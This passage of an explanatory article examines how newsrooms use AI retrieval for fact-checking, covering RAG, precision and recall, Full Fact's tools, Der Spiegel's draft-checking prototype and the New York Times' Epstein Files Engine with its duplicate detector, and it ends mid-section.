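# AI Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking Inside Newsrooms, and the Risk of Skipped Verification

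## How newsrooms check facts and how AI document search works

AI evidence retrieval uses AI software to search a large body of documents for passages that bear on a statement in a news story. Journalists run these searches on their own outlet's archive, court files and official records, leaked or released papers, and other outlets' reports. The New York Times, for example, has a search agent for about three million pages of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. These tools appeal to journalists because they save time. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) cites an estimate that a journalist can need a full day to verify a single claim. The risk is that a journalist will trust the result and never open the source, especially when a deadline is close.

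A claim here is a single statement of fact that someone can check. Verification means establishing, before publication, that a statement is true and correctly attributed. People use "fact-checking" more loosely, for two different jobs.

### Checking one's own story and checking other people's claims

*Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) distinguishes internal from external fact-checking. In internal fact-checking, a newsroom checks its own story before publishing it. In external fact-checking, an organisation publishes a judgement on something already in circulation, such as a minister's statistic or a viral post.

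Time and The New Yorker set up the first dedicated internal fact-checking departments in the 1920s. By one estimate, the big American newsweeklies of the 1980s had one checker for every three or four correspondents, but Time and Newsweek closed their departments in 1996. Most daily newspapers never had one and relied on copy editors, who had many other duties. Mariam Elba, who once led the fact-checking desk at The Intercept, writes in a guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that full-time checkers are now rare and that reporters commonly check their own stories, with the legal department making the final decision.

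Wudan Yan, founder of the fact-checking agency Factual, says that reporters who go back over their own work are double-checking, whereas fact-checking is closer to the peer review of a scientific paper. Armstrong (2026), a former daily newspaper reporter, reports this distinction in *What does it mean to fact-check a story?* and admits to having got it wrong. The distinction matters for AI search because in many newsrooms the person who runs the search will also be the only person who checks the result.

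Graves and Amazeen cite a February 2018 count of 149 organisations dedicated to external fact-checking, in 53 countries. Full Fact, a British charity, builds AI tools for this work. Its software collects material from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media, and splits it into single sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. A language model then labels the claims by type so that the software can drop some of them, such as predictions, which nobody can verify yet. Full Fact's AI team describes the next steps in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). One tool scores each claim for how likely it is to be worth a checker's time. Another compares new sentences with claims that Full Fact has already checked, so that staff can write to a politician who keeps repeating an old error.

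According to Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025*, 29 organisations in 14 countries used the tools that year. The tools seem to save time, at least by users' own account. *Strengthening Arab fact checking*, also from Full Fact, reports a survey of Arab fact-checking organisations in which only one had previously finished its media monitoring in less than an hour a day. With the tools, eight could extract the claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour.

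The AI team asks models questions they can answer from the text, such as who is making a claim or whether two claims mean the same thing. It never asks a model whether a claim is true. Later experience has supported this caution. When Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about fake images and false claims in circulation, several gave it misinformation, both before and after it had written about those claims.

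Full Fact's software looks for claims. A newsroom checking its own story already has the claims, in the draft, and needs the evidence.

### The steps of a newsroom check

Practice varies from one outlet to the next, but a routine check goes roughly like this:

1. The checker picks out the claims. Elba's own habit is to footnote the source of every factual sentence while drafting; other reporters put each statement on a row of a spreadsheet, beside the link, file name or audio timecode that supports it. Some claims deserve more care than others, and Elba's list of priorities includes anything that disparages a person or organisation, financial information that nobody has reported before, casualty figures, and summaries of laws or studies.
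2. The checker finds evidence. This is the step called evidence retrieval, and it may mean opening the file that the reporter named or, if the reporter named nothing usable, going to look for one.
3. The checker judges the evidence. Is the document authentic, and does it concern the same person, the same year and the same quantity as the sentence in the draft? The training module *Sourcing and Record Keeping* recommends primary sources, meaning first-hand evidence such as a transcript or a government record, and at least three secondary ones where no primary source is available.
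4. The checker asks people: those the story quotes, those it accuses, and sometimes experts.
5. Someone decides whether the sentence stays, changes or goes. At The Intercept the checkers asked themselves whether they were confident that the statement was true, whether their evidence would persuade a sceptic, and whether they could imagine realistic counter-evidence that would force a correction. If the writer and the checker disagree, an editor normally settles it.

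Much of what checkers verify can be found in documents. According to Elba, the errors they meet most often come from writing from memory, such as a wrong job title, a wrong date, a misremembered figure, or a superlative that isn't true. A good search tool suits these cases because the right title or date is on a page somewhere, and the only difficulty is finding that page quickly.

Researchers who try to automate fact-checking usually divide it into three stages, which Nichols and colleagues list as detecting the claim, retrieving evidence, and deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. Unlike the newsroom process, the automated version has no stage for asking people.

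### What documents cannot settle

Fact-checkers can compare a quotation from an interview with the recording, if one exists. *How to work with fact checkers* (Cross, 2025) explains that they ask reporters for recordings and transcripts. They also telephone the sources. A recording can confirm a person's words, but not whether the reporter understood them or whether they were true. If nobody recorded the conversation, the only evidence is the reporter's notes and the other person's memory.

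New Yorker staff writer Zach Helfand, in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *The History of The New Yorker’s Vaunted Fact-Checking Department*, writes that the magazine's checkers speak to virtually every source in a piece, named or unnamed, and to people mentioned only in passing. They don't read quotations aloud or seek approval. Sources can point out errors and supply context, but they can't make changes. For one 17,000-word article about an Iraqi SWAT team, two checkers called all 42 people in it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Some answered during combat and asked the checkers to call back later.

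Fact-checkers can also get false answers when they call people. News Literacy Matters' *How do journalists fact check without using the internet* (2020) describes an article that The Atlantic retracted. The magazine's checker had asked a woman in the story whether she had a child, and she said yes. Her lawyer later told The Atlantic that she had no son, and this time the editors corroborated the answer independently. This is called cross-checking, which means testing information from one source against at least one other, independent source.

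A reply from someone accused in a story doesn't exist until a journalist asks for it. Maisonneuve (2017), a Canadian magazine, tells its writers to try to reach the person several times and in several ways, explain that others have criticized them, and give a deadline for answering. The magazine's checker contacts the person again later, but should never be the first to do so. If the story is about a bad landlord, an archive search might find what the landlord told another paper three years ago, but it can't produce an answer to this week's accusation or shorten the time the landlord fairly needs to give one. The *Fact-Checking Tutorial FAQ* lists the "no-surprises" letter to the subject of an investigation, and a last round of calls to confirm quotations, as work separate from checking the hard facts.

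True facts can also mislead. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, observe that a news report can mislead through omissions, missing context or doubtful sourcing, none of which can be reduced to a single proposition that a system could mark true or false. Full Fact's review of 2025 gives an example. The British government celebrated a rise of 3.6 million hospital appointments as a "massive increase". The rise was real, but it was smaller than the previous year's, which took place under the previous government. A checker who searched for the figure would have found it and passed the sentence. The comparison was also in the records, but a person had to think of asking for it.

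Software can help check whether a leaked file is authentic by comparing its dates, letterheads and cross-references, which can expose a forgery. Often, though, the surest test is to phone the supposed author or recipient and ask.

AI search can take over much of the work of finding evidence and can help journalists judge it. How far they can rely on that help depends on how the tool works.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

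A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training and has no source page to cite. With retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the model answers from passages that a search has just found, usually with citations. Most newsroom tools that answer questions about documents work roughly this way. The process has four steps, and each can fail in a different way.

The software first splits documents into passages, since whole documents are too long and too mixed in content to compare with a question. Zhang and colleagues ran a contest for RAG systems on a collection of about 11 million web documents, split into about 114 million passages. Each passage was ten sentences long and began five sentences after the previous one, so neighbouring passages overlapped by half. The overlap helps keep related sentences together, but only when they are close to each other. If an article makes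 an accusation in its fourth sentence and reports the denial in its seventeenth, no ten-sentence passage contains both, and a search for the accusation may return it without the denial. A passage can also lose the headline that dated it, or the name that its "he" refers to. Before splitting scanned pages, the software must convert the images to text, and any digit it misreads stays wrong in every later step.

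Next, a model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as coordinates for its meaning. Passages with similar meanings should end up pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors are parallel and close to 0 when they have little in common. Comparing vectors lets a search for "layoffs" find a passage about "job cuts", which a search for the exact word would miss. But two sentences about unemployment can also score highly when one is about Wales and the other about Scotland, a difference that matters to a journalist. Full Fact's claim matcher at first relied on vectors alone and often confused different people or places. The team added a component that recognises names and another that tags parts of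 speech, then trained a further model to predict whether two sentences matched. The result was far more accurate. Without a similar correction, a newsroom tool can return a genuine passage about the wrong person.

The third step is ranking. The software also turns the journalist's question into a vector, sorts the passages by similarity to it, and keeps the top ten or thirty. Some systems rank by shared words instead, or combine the two methods. The model that writes the answer never receives the passages below the cut-off. A high rank means only that a passage resembles the question, and the passage may still be out of date or wrong. Nichols and colleagues complain that fact-checking systems often treat retrieved evidence as credible because the search ranked it highly, even though highly ranked pages can contain misinformation. They also warn of people planting false material for such systems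 to find.

Finally, a language model reads the selected passages and writes an answer with citations. At this step the model can hallucinate, which means presenting something as fact or quotation when no source supports it. Elba's guide mentions the American lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. RAG makes that kind of invention less likely and easier to catch, because there is a passage to compare the answer with, but it doesn't rule it out. A model can fill a gap from its training, merge two passages about different events, drop a "reportedly", or put quotation marks around a paraphrase. The citation may also lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

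Some published results show that retrieving more evidence doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes. Nichols and colleagues had language models write short background profiles of news outlets, with and without retrieved documents, and compared them with profiles written by people. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, retrieval raised the share of facts on which the two profiles agreed from 24.8% to 27.8%, but it also raised the share on which they disagreed, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the differences are slight, so the figures don't show how often a current newsroom tool errs. But they do suggest measuring how much of the evidence an answer covers separately from how much of the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues scored the two separately in their contest. When a report both supported and contradicted an expected answer, their assessors counted it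 as a contradiction.

### Precision, recall and the empty result

Precision and recall measure how well the search performs. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the system finds.

Imagine an archive with 20 passages that bear on a claim. A reporter puts a question to the tool, which returns 10 passages, and 8 of them turn out to be relevant. Then

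precision = 8 / 10 = 0.8

recall = 8 / 20 = 0.4

The search returns ten passages, eight of them relevant, but misses 12 other relevant passages, one of which may be the correction or the denial. The reporter can discard the two irrelevant results in a minute but can't tell from the screen that anything is missing, so the search looks excellent.

Precision is also easier for a newsroom to measure than recall. A reporter can estimate precision just by reading the results. Calculating recall requires knowing that there were 20 relevant passages to find, and a newsroom that already knew this would not have needed the search. A reporter can roughly test recall by searching for things they know are in the archive and counting how many turn up, but few will do this when they are busy.

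The usual remedy for low recall is to ask for more results, which gives the reporter more to read. If the tool now returns 40 passages, 16 of them relevant, recall doubles to 0.8, with four relevant passages still missing. Precision halves to 0.4, and the reporter has four times as much to read, most of it irrelevant.

An empty search result therefore doesn't prove that something is untrue. Suppose the tool with a recall of 0.4, which misses 12 of 20 relevant passages, searches an archive where only one passage would disprove a sentence in the draft. If its misses are random, it has a 60% chance of missing that passage. If two passages would disprove the sentence, the chance of missing both is still about 35% (12/20 × 11/19). Real misses are not random, and the chance of missing both may be higher because passages that use an unexpected word or misspell a name tend to be missed together.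 An empty result shows only that one tool found nothing for one query in one collection. It can't support a sentence such as "the company never disclosed the payment", so a newsroom that wants to print that sentence needs to ask the company.

Low recall is much less of a problem when the tool finds evidence. If the tool returns a page on which the company discloses the payment, the reporter can open the page and read it, so low recall no longer matters for that claim.

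### Searching only trusted collections

One common safeguard is to let the tool search only a trusted collection instead of the open web, meaning documents the newsroom has chosen, such as its own archive, court files or official records. This excludes anonymous blogs and content farms, makes it much harder for outsiders to plant material, and lets the journalist know where each document came from. A fixed collection also doesn't change between searches. Nichols and colleagues note that research teams who worked with stored copies of web pages found their results easier to reproduce and unaffected when pages vanished. The size of the benefit depends on the case, and tests of RealTiCheck, a system for claims less than a day old, measured it.

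The limit controls where a passage comes from, but a passage from a good source can still be false. Archives preserve errors. For example, a newspaper's archive may hold an article from the first morning of a story with the early death toll, and the corrected figure may be in a separate article from two days later that the search ranks lower or misses. Official records can also contain false claims. A court file is excellent evidence that a plaintiff alleged something but poor evidence that it happened, which is why Elba tells reporters to read the documents from both sides of a case. *Sourcing and Record Keeping* notes that diaries and autobiographies may contain lies even though they are primary sources.

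A search also cannot find records that nobody made or that nobody added to the collection. Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi of the Colonist Report raised this problem at a Reuters Institute conference in March 2026, according to iMEdD Lab's summary, *AI and the Future of News*. For example, reliable data are often lacking for rural areas, and AI has little to offer there. Kevin-Alerechi said a reporter can go to these places and look.

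A shared origin is the hardest problem to notice. Ten articles that reprint a figure from one news-agency story can look like ten confirmations, but they are one source, and comparing them does not cross-check the figure. *Sourcing and Record Keeping* warns checkers about this when they use newspaper articles as evidence.

A source's prestige offers little protection against error. In 2025 Full Fact investigated the claim that Britain has the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world, which came from unreliable research by a wellness company. The libraries of both Houses of Parliament, the Scottish government, the Lancet and the BMJ all issued corrections as a result. Any editor would have gladly put all of them on a list of trusted sources. Before the corrections, a search limited to that list could have returned several relevant passages that all agreed and were accurately cited. The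 search would have had perfect precision, because precision measures whether the passages returned are relevant to the question, regardless of whether they are correct.

To find the common origin, someone has to open each passage and trace its figure to the source. A fluent answer with respectable citations makes that work look unnecessary, and people are prone to automation bias, the well-known tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can affect even careful people, and researchers have looked for it in experiments on people who check claims with AI help.

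## Der Spiegel: AI that checks a draft before publication

Der Spiegel is a German weekly news magazine that also publishes online throughout the day. It has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, which in 2024 was testing an AI tool that flags statements in a draft that may be wrong. Most AI search tools answer a journalist's question, whereas this one starts from the draft, as a human checker does. It leaves most of the draft unmarked, so errors it misses could be published if no one checks the unmarked part.

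### The checking department

The department grew out of a press archive that the magazine's founder, Rudolf Augstein, began in 1947 with a box of newspaper clippings. When an archivist pointed out a serious error in an article already in print, Augstein told the archive to check earlier in future. In *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*, Hauke Janssen, then head of the department, describes a staff of roughly 70 "documentation journalists" who work in sections by subject and often have doctorates in their fields. CJR's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) reports that the checker for medical stories was a former doctor. An undated company profile, *Der Spiegel*, gives a figure of around 60 checkers, which is probably more recent.

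The fact-checkers also do research for the writers. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, told CJR that, roughly speaking, they were researchers from Monday to Wednesday and checkers on Thursday and Friday, and that their relationship with the author became more adversarial once checking began. For both jobs they use Digas, the magazine's own press database, which holds more than 100 million texts and grows by about 60,000 articles a week.

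Checking starts after an editor has finished with the manuscript. The checker underlines every verifiable piece of information and marks each as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. The checker ticks correct facts and writes corrections in the margin in red, with their source. The checker begins with the author's research material, but under Janssen's rules should look for other and, if possible, more accurate sources, and use the original study or company accounts instead of a press release. For quotations, checkers often replay tapes or consult the reporter's notes, according to an account of a 2009 workshop from Netzwerk Recherche (2015), a German association of investigative journalists. The checker and the author then discuss the corrections until they agree on a final version, which the checker rereads in case other changes have been made meanwhile.

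A 2008 thesis at the University of Hamburg counted all the corrections the department made to a single issue and found 1,153. Leaving out spelling and style, 449 were mistakes and 400 were imprecise passages, and the thesis rated more than 85% of these as relevant or very relevant. All of them had got past both the author and an editor.

A check like this suits a weekly magazine better than a website. Digiday's *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team*, published in 2017, reports that the team sometimes had only about 30 minutes to check an online article before publication. In those cases it focused mainly on dates, names, quotations and whether the sources were trustworthy. Der Spiegel also publishes too many articles a day for the department to check them all, and the AI tool was meant to narrow that gap.

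### How the tool works

The fullest public description of Der Spiegel's tool is *Case Study*, by the Online News Association (ONA), an organisation for digital journalists. It dates from about autumn 2024, when ONA was also advertising a live session with the Spiegel team (ONA, 2024).

A checker pastes the text of an article into the tool, and a language model extracts the factual statements, including names, dates, places and specific claims. This step replaces the underlining, and its mistakes are easy to overlook. If the model misses a statement, the later steps never process it. An extracted statement can also lose its context, as passages do when software splits a document. If the model then fills in the wrong name or event, it will check the wrong statement.

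Next, AI agents (language models that can carry out several steps and use tools) check each statement against what the model learned in training. They also search the web for pages that support or contradict it, a form of RAG. The tool gives every statement a confidence score, flags the ones with low scores, and shows sources that the checker can open. Fact-checkers then investigate the flagged statements in more depth. Only parts of this design were running in the prototype, and the case study doesn't specify which.

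As ONA describes it, the human step covers only the flagged statements, so an error with a high score is published without human review. ONA's claim that this step ensures a thorough check of all critical information before publication would be true only if every critical error received a low score.

In late 2024 the tool was in beta and Der Spiegel was considering a wider rollout. It was planned that the tool would also search Der Spiegel's own press database, and the department had already built a separate tool that could do this. In *Meet the AI leaders* (Nicoud, 2024), Ole Reissmann, the Spiegel group's AI director, said that journalists could now question the archive in plain language. During a debate about conscription, for instance, the archive tool found around 250 articles on military service and could summarise them, build timelines and point out contradictions between them. Reissmann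 also said that 90% of the archive's articles are not on the open web. A draft checker that searches only the web therefore misses most of what a Spiegel fact-checker would consult, and connecting the two tools looks like an obvious improvement.

It isn't publicly clear whether Der Spiegel did so, or whether the draft checker ever left beta. The magazine doesn't seem to have released figures on how many errors the tool catches. AI work in the department has evidently continued, since its AI project manager became its deputy head in September 2025, according to Medientage's speaker profile *Dr. Gerret von Nordheim*.

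### Why a model's own knowledge is weak evidence

Suppose a draft gives the year a minister took office. If the tool finds the government's page about the minister, the checker can read the date there. If the model only labels the year as correct, the checker has no page to open, and nobody can easily find out whether the answer came from the government or from articles that copied a mistake. The model's training data also ends at a fixed date, so the model may confirm a job title that someone gave up last month.

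Under the department's rules, a statement counts as verified only if reliable sources or experts confirm it. A model answering from its own knowledge is neither, so its agreement doesn't verify a statement and shouldn't be used to dismiss a doubt. Its disagreement is more useful, because it is a quick way to find possible errors. If the model gives a different year from the one in the draft, for example, the checker has a good reason to look it up.

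According to XplaiNLP's *Interview with BR*, a Bavarian broadcaster, Vera Schmitt, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, considers chatbots unreliable for fact-checking because they are designed to produce statistically probable text and don't verify whether it is true. Journalists' errors are often plausible too. At the 2009 workshop, Janssen described a reporter who had put an invented quotation from a minister into a draft as a placeholder. It sounded authentic, and the checkers, short of time, missed it. A model that judged by plausibility would probably have missed it too. A search for the exact words would have found nothing, which would at least have been a warning. One of the lessons in ONA's case study is that journalism needs a customised system that puts accuracy above plausibility.

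*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) found that models working without documents brought no significant improvement in checking isolated statements, even with information about the period in question. It also cites research in which models had more trouble confirming true statements than spotting false ones. In a draft checker, that weakness would produce many false alarms. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger, so a current version of the tool would probably do better, but it still couldn't give the checker a page to open unless it searched for one.

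Web search also works poorly for new reporting. If Der Spiegel is about to reveal that a company paid a bribe, no web page will confirm it yet. The tool can either flag every exclusive statement, which the checker could do without it, or judge such statements by how plausible they sound. The evidence is in the reporter's documents and recordings, which a newsroom may not want to send to an outside AI company. ONA lists data protection among the problems the team was still working on, particularly for confidential research material.

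### What a confidence score measures

The case study doesn't explain how the tool calculates its score. Developers commonly get such a score by asking the model for a number, looking at the probabilities it assigns to its own words, or running the same check several times and counting how often the answers agree. These methods measure how strongly the model favors an answer, but they don't directly measure whether the answer is true, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Giving the model source documents doesn't fully solve this, because models may still make confident claims that go beyond their sources, as *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) warns.

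A score can serve as a probability only after it has been calibrated, which means comparing scores with results and adjusting them until, for example, about 90% of statements scored at 90% turn out to be correct. Der Spiegel could do this more easily than most newsrooms, because its checkers already mark every verifiable statement in a manuscript. Its fact-checking department could run the tool on unchecked versions of old manuscripts and count how many of the known errors it flags.

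Even a well-calibrated score leaves more risk than it seems to, because it applies to one statement at a time. If 48 statements each have a 98% chance of being correct, about one will be wrong on average (48 × 0.02 = 0.96). If the errors are independent, the chance that all 48 are correct is about 38% (0.98⁴⁸).

A low score may also mean either that the tool found a page that contradicts the statement or that it found nothing, whereas the department has separate marks for "incorrect" and "not verifiable". The score doesn't reflect how much harm an error would do, so a wrong founding date and a false accusation of fraud could both get 70%. It may not cover context either, although the department's rules require a fact to be correct both on its own and in context. In a study that EJO's *Fact-checking* summarises, fact-checkers had difficulty communicating similar scores from tools that detect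 AI content, such as "60–70% AI-generated".

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A draft has 60 factual statements, and 3 of them are wrong. The tool flags 12 statements, including 2 of the 3 errors. Then

precision = 2 / 12 ≈ 0.17

recall = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67

Ten of the 12 flags are false alarms, but the flags are still informative. A flagged statement has a 1 in 6 chance of being wrong, eight times the 1 in 48 chance for an unflagged one.

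Suppose a checker needs two minutes per statement and recognises every error they look at. The table compares five ways of working. The figures for a 30-minute check are averages that hold if errors are spread evenly through the draft and through its unflagged part.

| Way of working | Statements checked | Time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flagged statements only | 12 | 24 minutes | 1 |
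| All 60, flagged ones first | 60 | 2 hours | 0 |
| 30 minutes, flagged ones first | 15 | 30 minutes | 0.94 |
| 30 minutes, from the top, without the tool | 15 | 30 minutes | 2.25 |

Checking only the flagged statements saves 96 minutes compared with a full check, but the article is published with one error. A full check of all 60 statements removes every error but saves no time. The tool still helps a little with a full check, because the checker finds two errors in the first 24 minutes, while there is still time to call a source or ask the author.

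The tool makes the biggest difference when the checker has only 30 minutes, but the last row is a little unfair to human checkers. A Spiegel checker in a hurry would go first to the dates, names and quotations instead of starting at the top, and would probably find more errors that way. A proper test should compare the tool with this habit.

The example also assumes that human checks are perfect, but they missed the invented quotation from the minister and much worse fabrications. In 2018 it emerged that the Spiegel reporter Claas Relotius had fabricated material in a number of articles. Der Spiegel set up a commission to investigate the case and look for systemic causes in the checking department. A web search might expose an invented detail that public records contradict, but it can't establish what someone told a reporter in private.

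For the same reason, the tool should be best at catching errors that public sources contradict, such as a wrong date or job title, and worst at catching errors in what the reporter alone has found out. In an investigation, those findings are often the statements that could ruin someone's reputation. If a tool with a recall of two-thirds had checked the issue with 449 mistakes, it would have missed about 150 of them.

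### More articles checked, or less checking per article

The best argument for the tool is that many online articles would otherwise get no check from the department. Suppose a checker has two hours for five articles like the one in the example, with 15 errors between them. Without the tool, the checker can fully check only one article, which leaves 12 errors. With it, the checker can check just the flagged statements in all five articles in the same two hours, which leaves 5 errors. This large improvement doesn't require an especially good tool.

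But the article that would have had a full check now contains an error. If it is an investigation that accuses someone of a crime, that one error could easily do more damage than the eight the checker removed from the other four articles. It therefore makes sense to use flags alone for routine articles that nobody would have checked, and to keep the full check for investigations. A publisher under pressure to cut costs may be tempted to use flags alone for both.

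The main objection is that a statement the AI tool hasn't flagged looks as if someone has approved it. When the department checks a manuscript by hand, it ticks each correct fact. An unmarked statement is one nobody has dealt with yet, and a checker used to this system would know to go back to it. In the AI tool, a statement may have no flag because it scored well or because the model never extracted it, and the missing flag encourages the checker to move on in both cases.

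A better tool may make this worse, because people check a system's output less the more reliable it normally is, Horn (2026) writes in *„Ein Prinzip, das beruhigt“*. An editor will read a language model's work closely if it gets every third sentence wrong, but hardly at all if it confuses a name once a fortnight. Editors may not even read the sources that a tool supplies. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, says, "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets."

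Horn also complains that German media companies promise a human will have the last word on AI output but rarely write down who checks what. The German news agency dpa is a partial exception. Its internal guide requires the person responsible for the original text to check the AI version too, and sets out the steps with an example. A newsroom with a draft checker would need a similar rule for unflagged statements. It could require a person to check every quotation and accusation, whatever its score, and have the tool label all other unflagged statements "not checked by a person".

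Checkers could also review a few randomly chosen unflagged statements in each article. In the example, checking 5 of the 48 would catch the remaining error only about 10% of the time. Over 100 such articles, though, the checkers would examine 500 unflagged statements and find about 10 errors, enough to estimate roughly how many the tool was missing.

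## The New York Times: searching three million pages of Epstein files

The New York Times built the Epstein Files Engine in early 2026 to help reporters search about three million pages when they have only a name or a hunch. Der Spiegel's tool, by contrast, starts from a finished draft. The reporter types a question in plain English, and a few minutes later an AI agent returns a report that cites the pages it used. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in more detail than newsrooms usually publish, including how much journalists used it and how often its filter for duplicate pages made mistakes. Those mistakes can keep relevant pages out of a reporter's results.

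### Why keyword search was not enough

On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice published more than three million pages about Epstein, along with over 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. A law that President Trump had signed the previous November required the release. The material came from criminal cases in Florida and New York, several FBI investigations and the inquiries into Epstein's death. The Times counted 1.1 million emails.

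The files were in no identifiable order. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, reported for NPR that copies of the same emails and investigative records were scattered through the database, sometimes with different parts blacked out. Department of Justice officials explained in a letter to Congress that they had deliberately collected too much and that their offices had shared files in the past, which multiplied the copies. File names such as "EFTA00008716.pdf", which the Columbia Journalism Review mocked, were no help either.

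Two weeks after the release, about 24 Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3% of the material, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*, which summarises a Times article. At that pace, reviewing all of it would have taken them more than a year.

Editors at several news organisations told the Reuters Institute that the search function on the Department's website was very hard to use. Ravin Sampat of the BBC said it had no Boolean search, so reporters couldn't combine terms with "and", "or" or "not". The BBC copied the documents into its own database. The Guardian used an in-house system called Giant, and the Miami Herald loaded the files into Google's Pinpoint and a legal review platform called Everlaw.

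Reporters had good tools for large document collections long before this release. DocumentCloud lets newsrooms organise, annotate, search and publish documents. Pinpoint indexes huge leaks such as the Panama Papers and picks out the names in them, as does Datashare, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists maintains. Other tools run entirely on a newsroom's own computers.

Even a good keyword search, though, only works if the reporter knows what to search for. A reporter new to the Epstein story doesn't know all the companies, houses and nicknames that someone who has covered it for years would try. Nguyen and colleagues call this the "first mile" problem. The Epstein files were even harder to search because they were full of typing and scanning errors, Epstein and his associates used coded language, and many photographs had no text. Kirsten Danis, the senior investigations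 editor at the Times, told the Reuters Institute that her team knew dozens of terms to search for and that the real challenge was "finding the unknowns".

After a search finds a page that mentions the right person, a journalist still has to read the original document and check whether anyone has already reported what is in it before treating it as a lead. With so many news organisations working on the same files, that second check alone could take hours.

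Keyword search could still produce important stories. A BBC listener who tried initials, shortened names and places found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein. She sent it to the BBC, which reported it. Her find depended on imagining what to type, a task the Times tried to give to a language model.

### From a question to a cited report

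The Engine searches three collections. The first holds the January release and earlier Epstein files, such as court papers and documents that Congress published. The second is the Times's archive, and the third is a feed of headlines about Epstein from other news organisations.

Before anyone could ask questions, the team had to turn the files into database tables. Software extracted the text of each page. An image detection model found the photographs and screenshots embedded in the PDFs, and a second model wrote tags and captions for them. A reporter could then find a picture with a text search, as long as the second model had described it well.

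Nguyen and colleagues print an anonymised example of what happens next. A reporter asks what the files say about a certain person and how much of it is still unreported. A language model translates the question into three queries in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases:

1. The first query selects pages from the release that contain the person's name or a variant of it, and leaves out any page that the duplicate detector has flagged.
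2. The second selects Times articles that mention the person, newest first.
3. The third selects outside headlines with the person's name in them.

The Engine runs the queries separately, and the model then combines the results into a single report with citations and a section on existing coverage. Reporters who wanted a profile could enter just a name, and the Engine would look for what was new about that person.

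The first of these queries is still a keyword search. The model generates the variants of the name so the reporter doesn't have to, but the query will miss a page if a scanner misread the name in a way those variants don't cover. The third query looks only at headlines, so a fact in the tenth paragraph of a rival's article could appear to be new. A reporter can easily catch that mistake with an ordinary web search, but a missed page is much harder to notice.

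For every question, ordinary RAG retrieves a fixed number of the most similar passages. The Engine's model writes new queries for each question, so it can restrict a search to certain dates, combine tables, sort the results, or retrieve every matching page instead of the top ten. This helps with tasks such as building a timeline of contacts between two people, where the reporter wants all the emails in order.

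Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a typical RAG chatbot aims to give an authoritative final answer, whereas the Engine gives a reporter records to check. This difference depends more on how reporters use the tool than on how it works. In both cases, a language model writes the text after a search and can make the same mistakes. In the broad sense of the term, the Engine is a RAG system with a more flexible search.

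A model can also write a valid query that runs the wrong search, for instance by covering only one batch of the release. The database then returns results, or nothing, without showing an error, and a reporter who can't read SQL is unlikely to spot the problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite Spider 2.0, a 2025 test of model-written queries on realistic company databases, in which the best agent solved only 21.3% of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, and looking up a name is far simpler than most of those tasks. But reporters also asked for harder things, such as unreported financial transactions and networks of relationships.

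### How the duplicate detector scores two pages

The team wanted the Engine to report what was new, but duplicates made that harder. The Department had released some pages several times under different reference numbers, and others had already come out in court or through Congress. A search for identical files would have missed many of these copies, because two scans of the same page can differ in tilt, brightness and resolution.

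The team's solution, Diff, compares pages by their text and their appearance. It represents each page's text as a vector of 384 numbers, which can match two copies with different layouts. It also makes a fingerprint of each page's image by comparing the brightness of neighbouring points and recording 64 yes-or-no results. The fingerprint can match two scans even when software has garbled the words.

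Diff scales the text vector and the fingerprint to the same length, so that they carry equal weight, and joins them into one long vector with a constant 1 at the end. The score for a pair of pages is the cosine similarity of their long vectors. When both pages have text and an image, it simplifies to

*s* = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

If *s* is 0.92 or more, Diff flags the pages as duplicates.

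Suppose the text similarity of two pages is 0.98 and their visual similarity is 0.80. Then

*s* = (0.98 + 0.80 + 1) / 3 = 0.927

and Diff flags the pair. Numbers like these could easily come from a single email that the Department released twice, with a name blacked out in one copy. Nearly all the words agree, and the black bar changes the picture a little.

The constant keeps the formula from dividing by zero on blank pages, which have no text and an empty fingerprint. It also raises every score, so the 0.92 threshold is less strict than it sounds. Two pages with nothing in common get 0.33, and two pages reach 0.92 if their two similarities average 0.88. If the words match perfectly, a visual similarity of 0.76 is enough.

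Different documents can also pass. For example, two monthly statements from the same bank account might have a text similarity of 0.88 and a visual similarity of 0.92 (invented figures). Their score would be 0.933, higher than that of the email with the black bar, although the second statement might record a payment that the first doesn't.

A page with no readable text left can't match its unredacted version, because comparing only the images gives a score of at most 2/√6, or about 0.82. A page with one name blacked out is much more likely to count as a duplicate than a fully blacked-out page.

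### How often the detector was right

The team checked Diff's accuracy only after the busiest period of reporting had passed. They paired each of the 2,683,926 pages in the Times's inventory of the January release with the page most similar to it. They then sampled 400 of these pairs, oversampling those near the threshold, and one person labelled them all. Identical pages with different reference numbers counted as exact duplicates, the same page with different redactions as a near-duplicate, and two different records on the same form as distinct.

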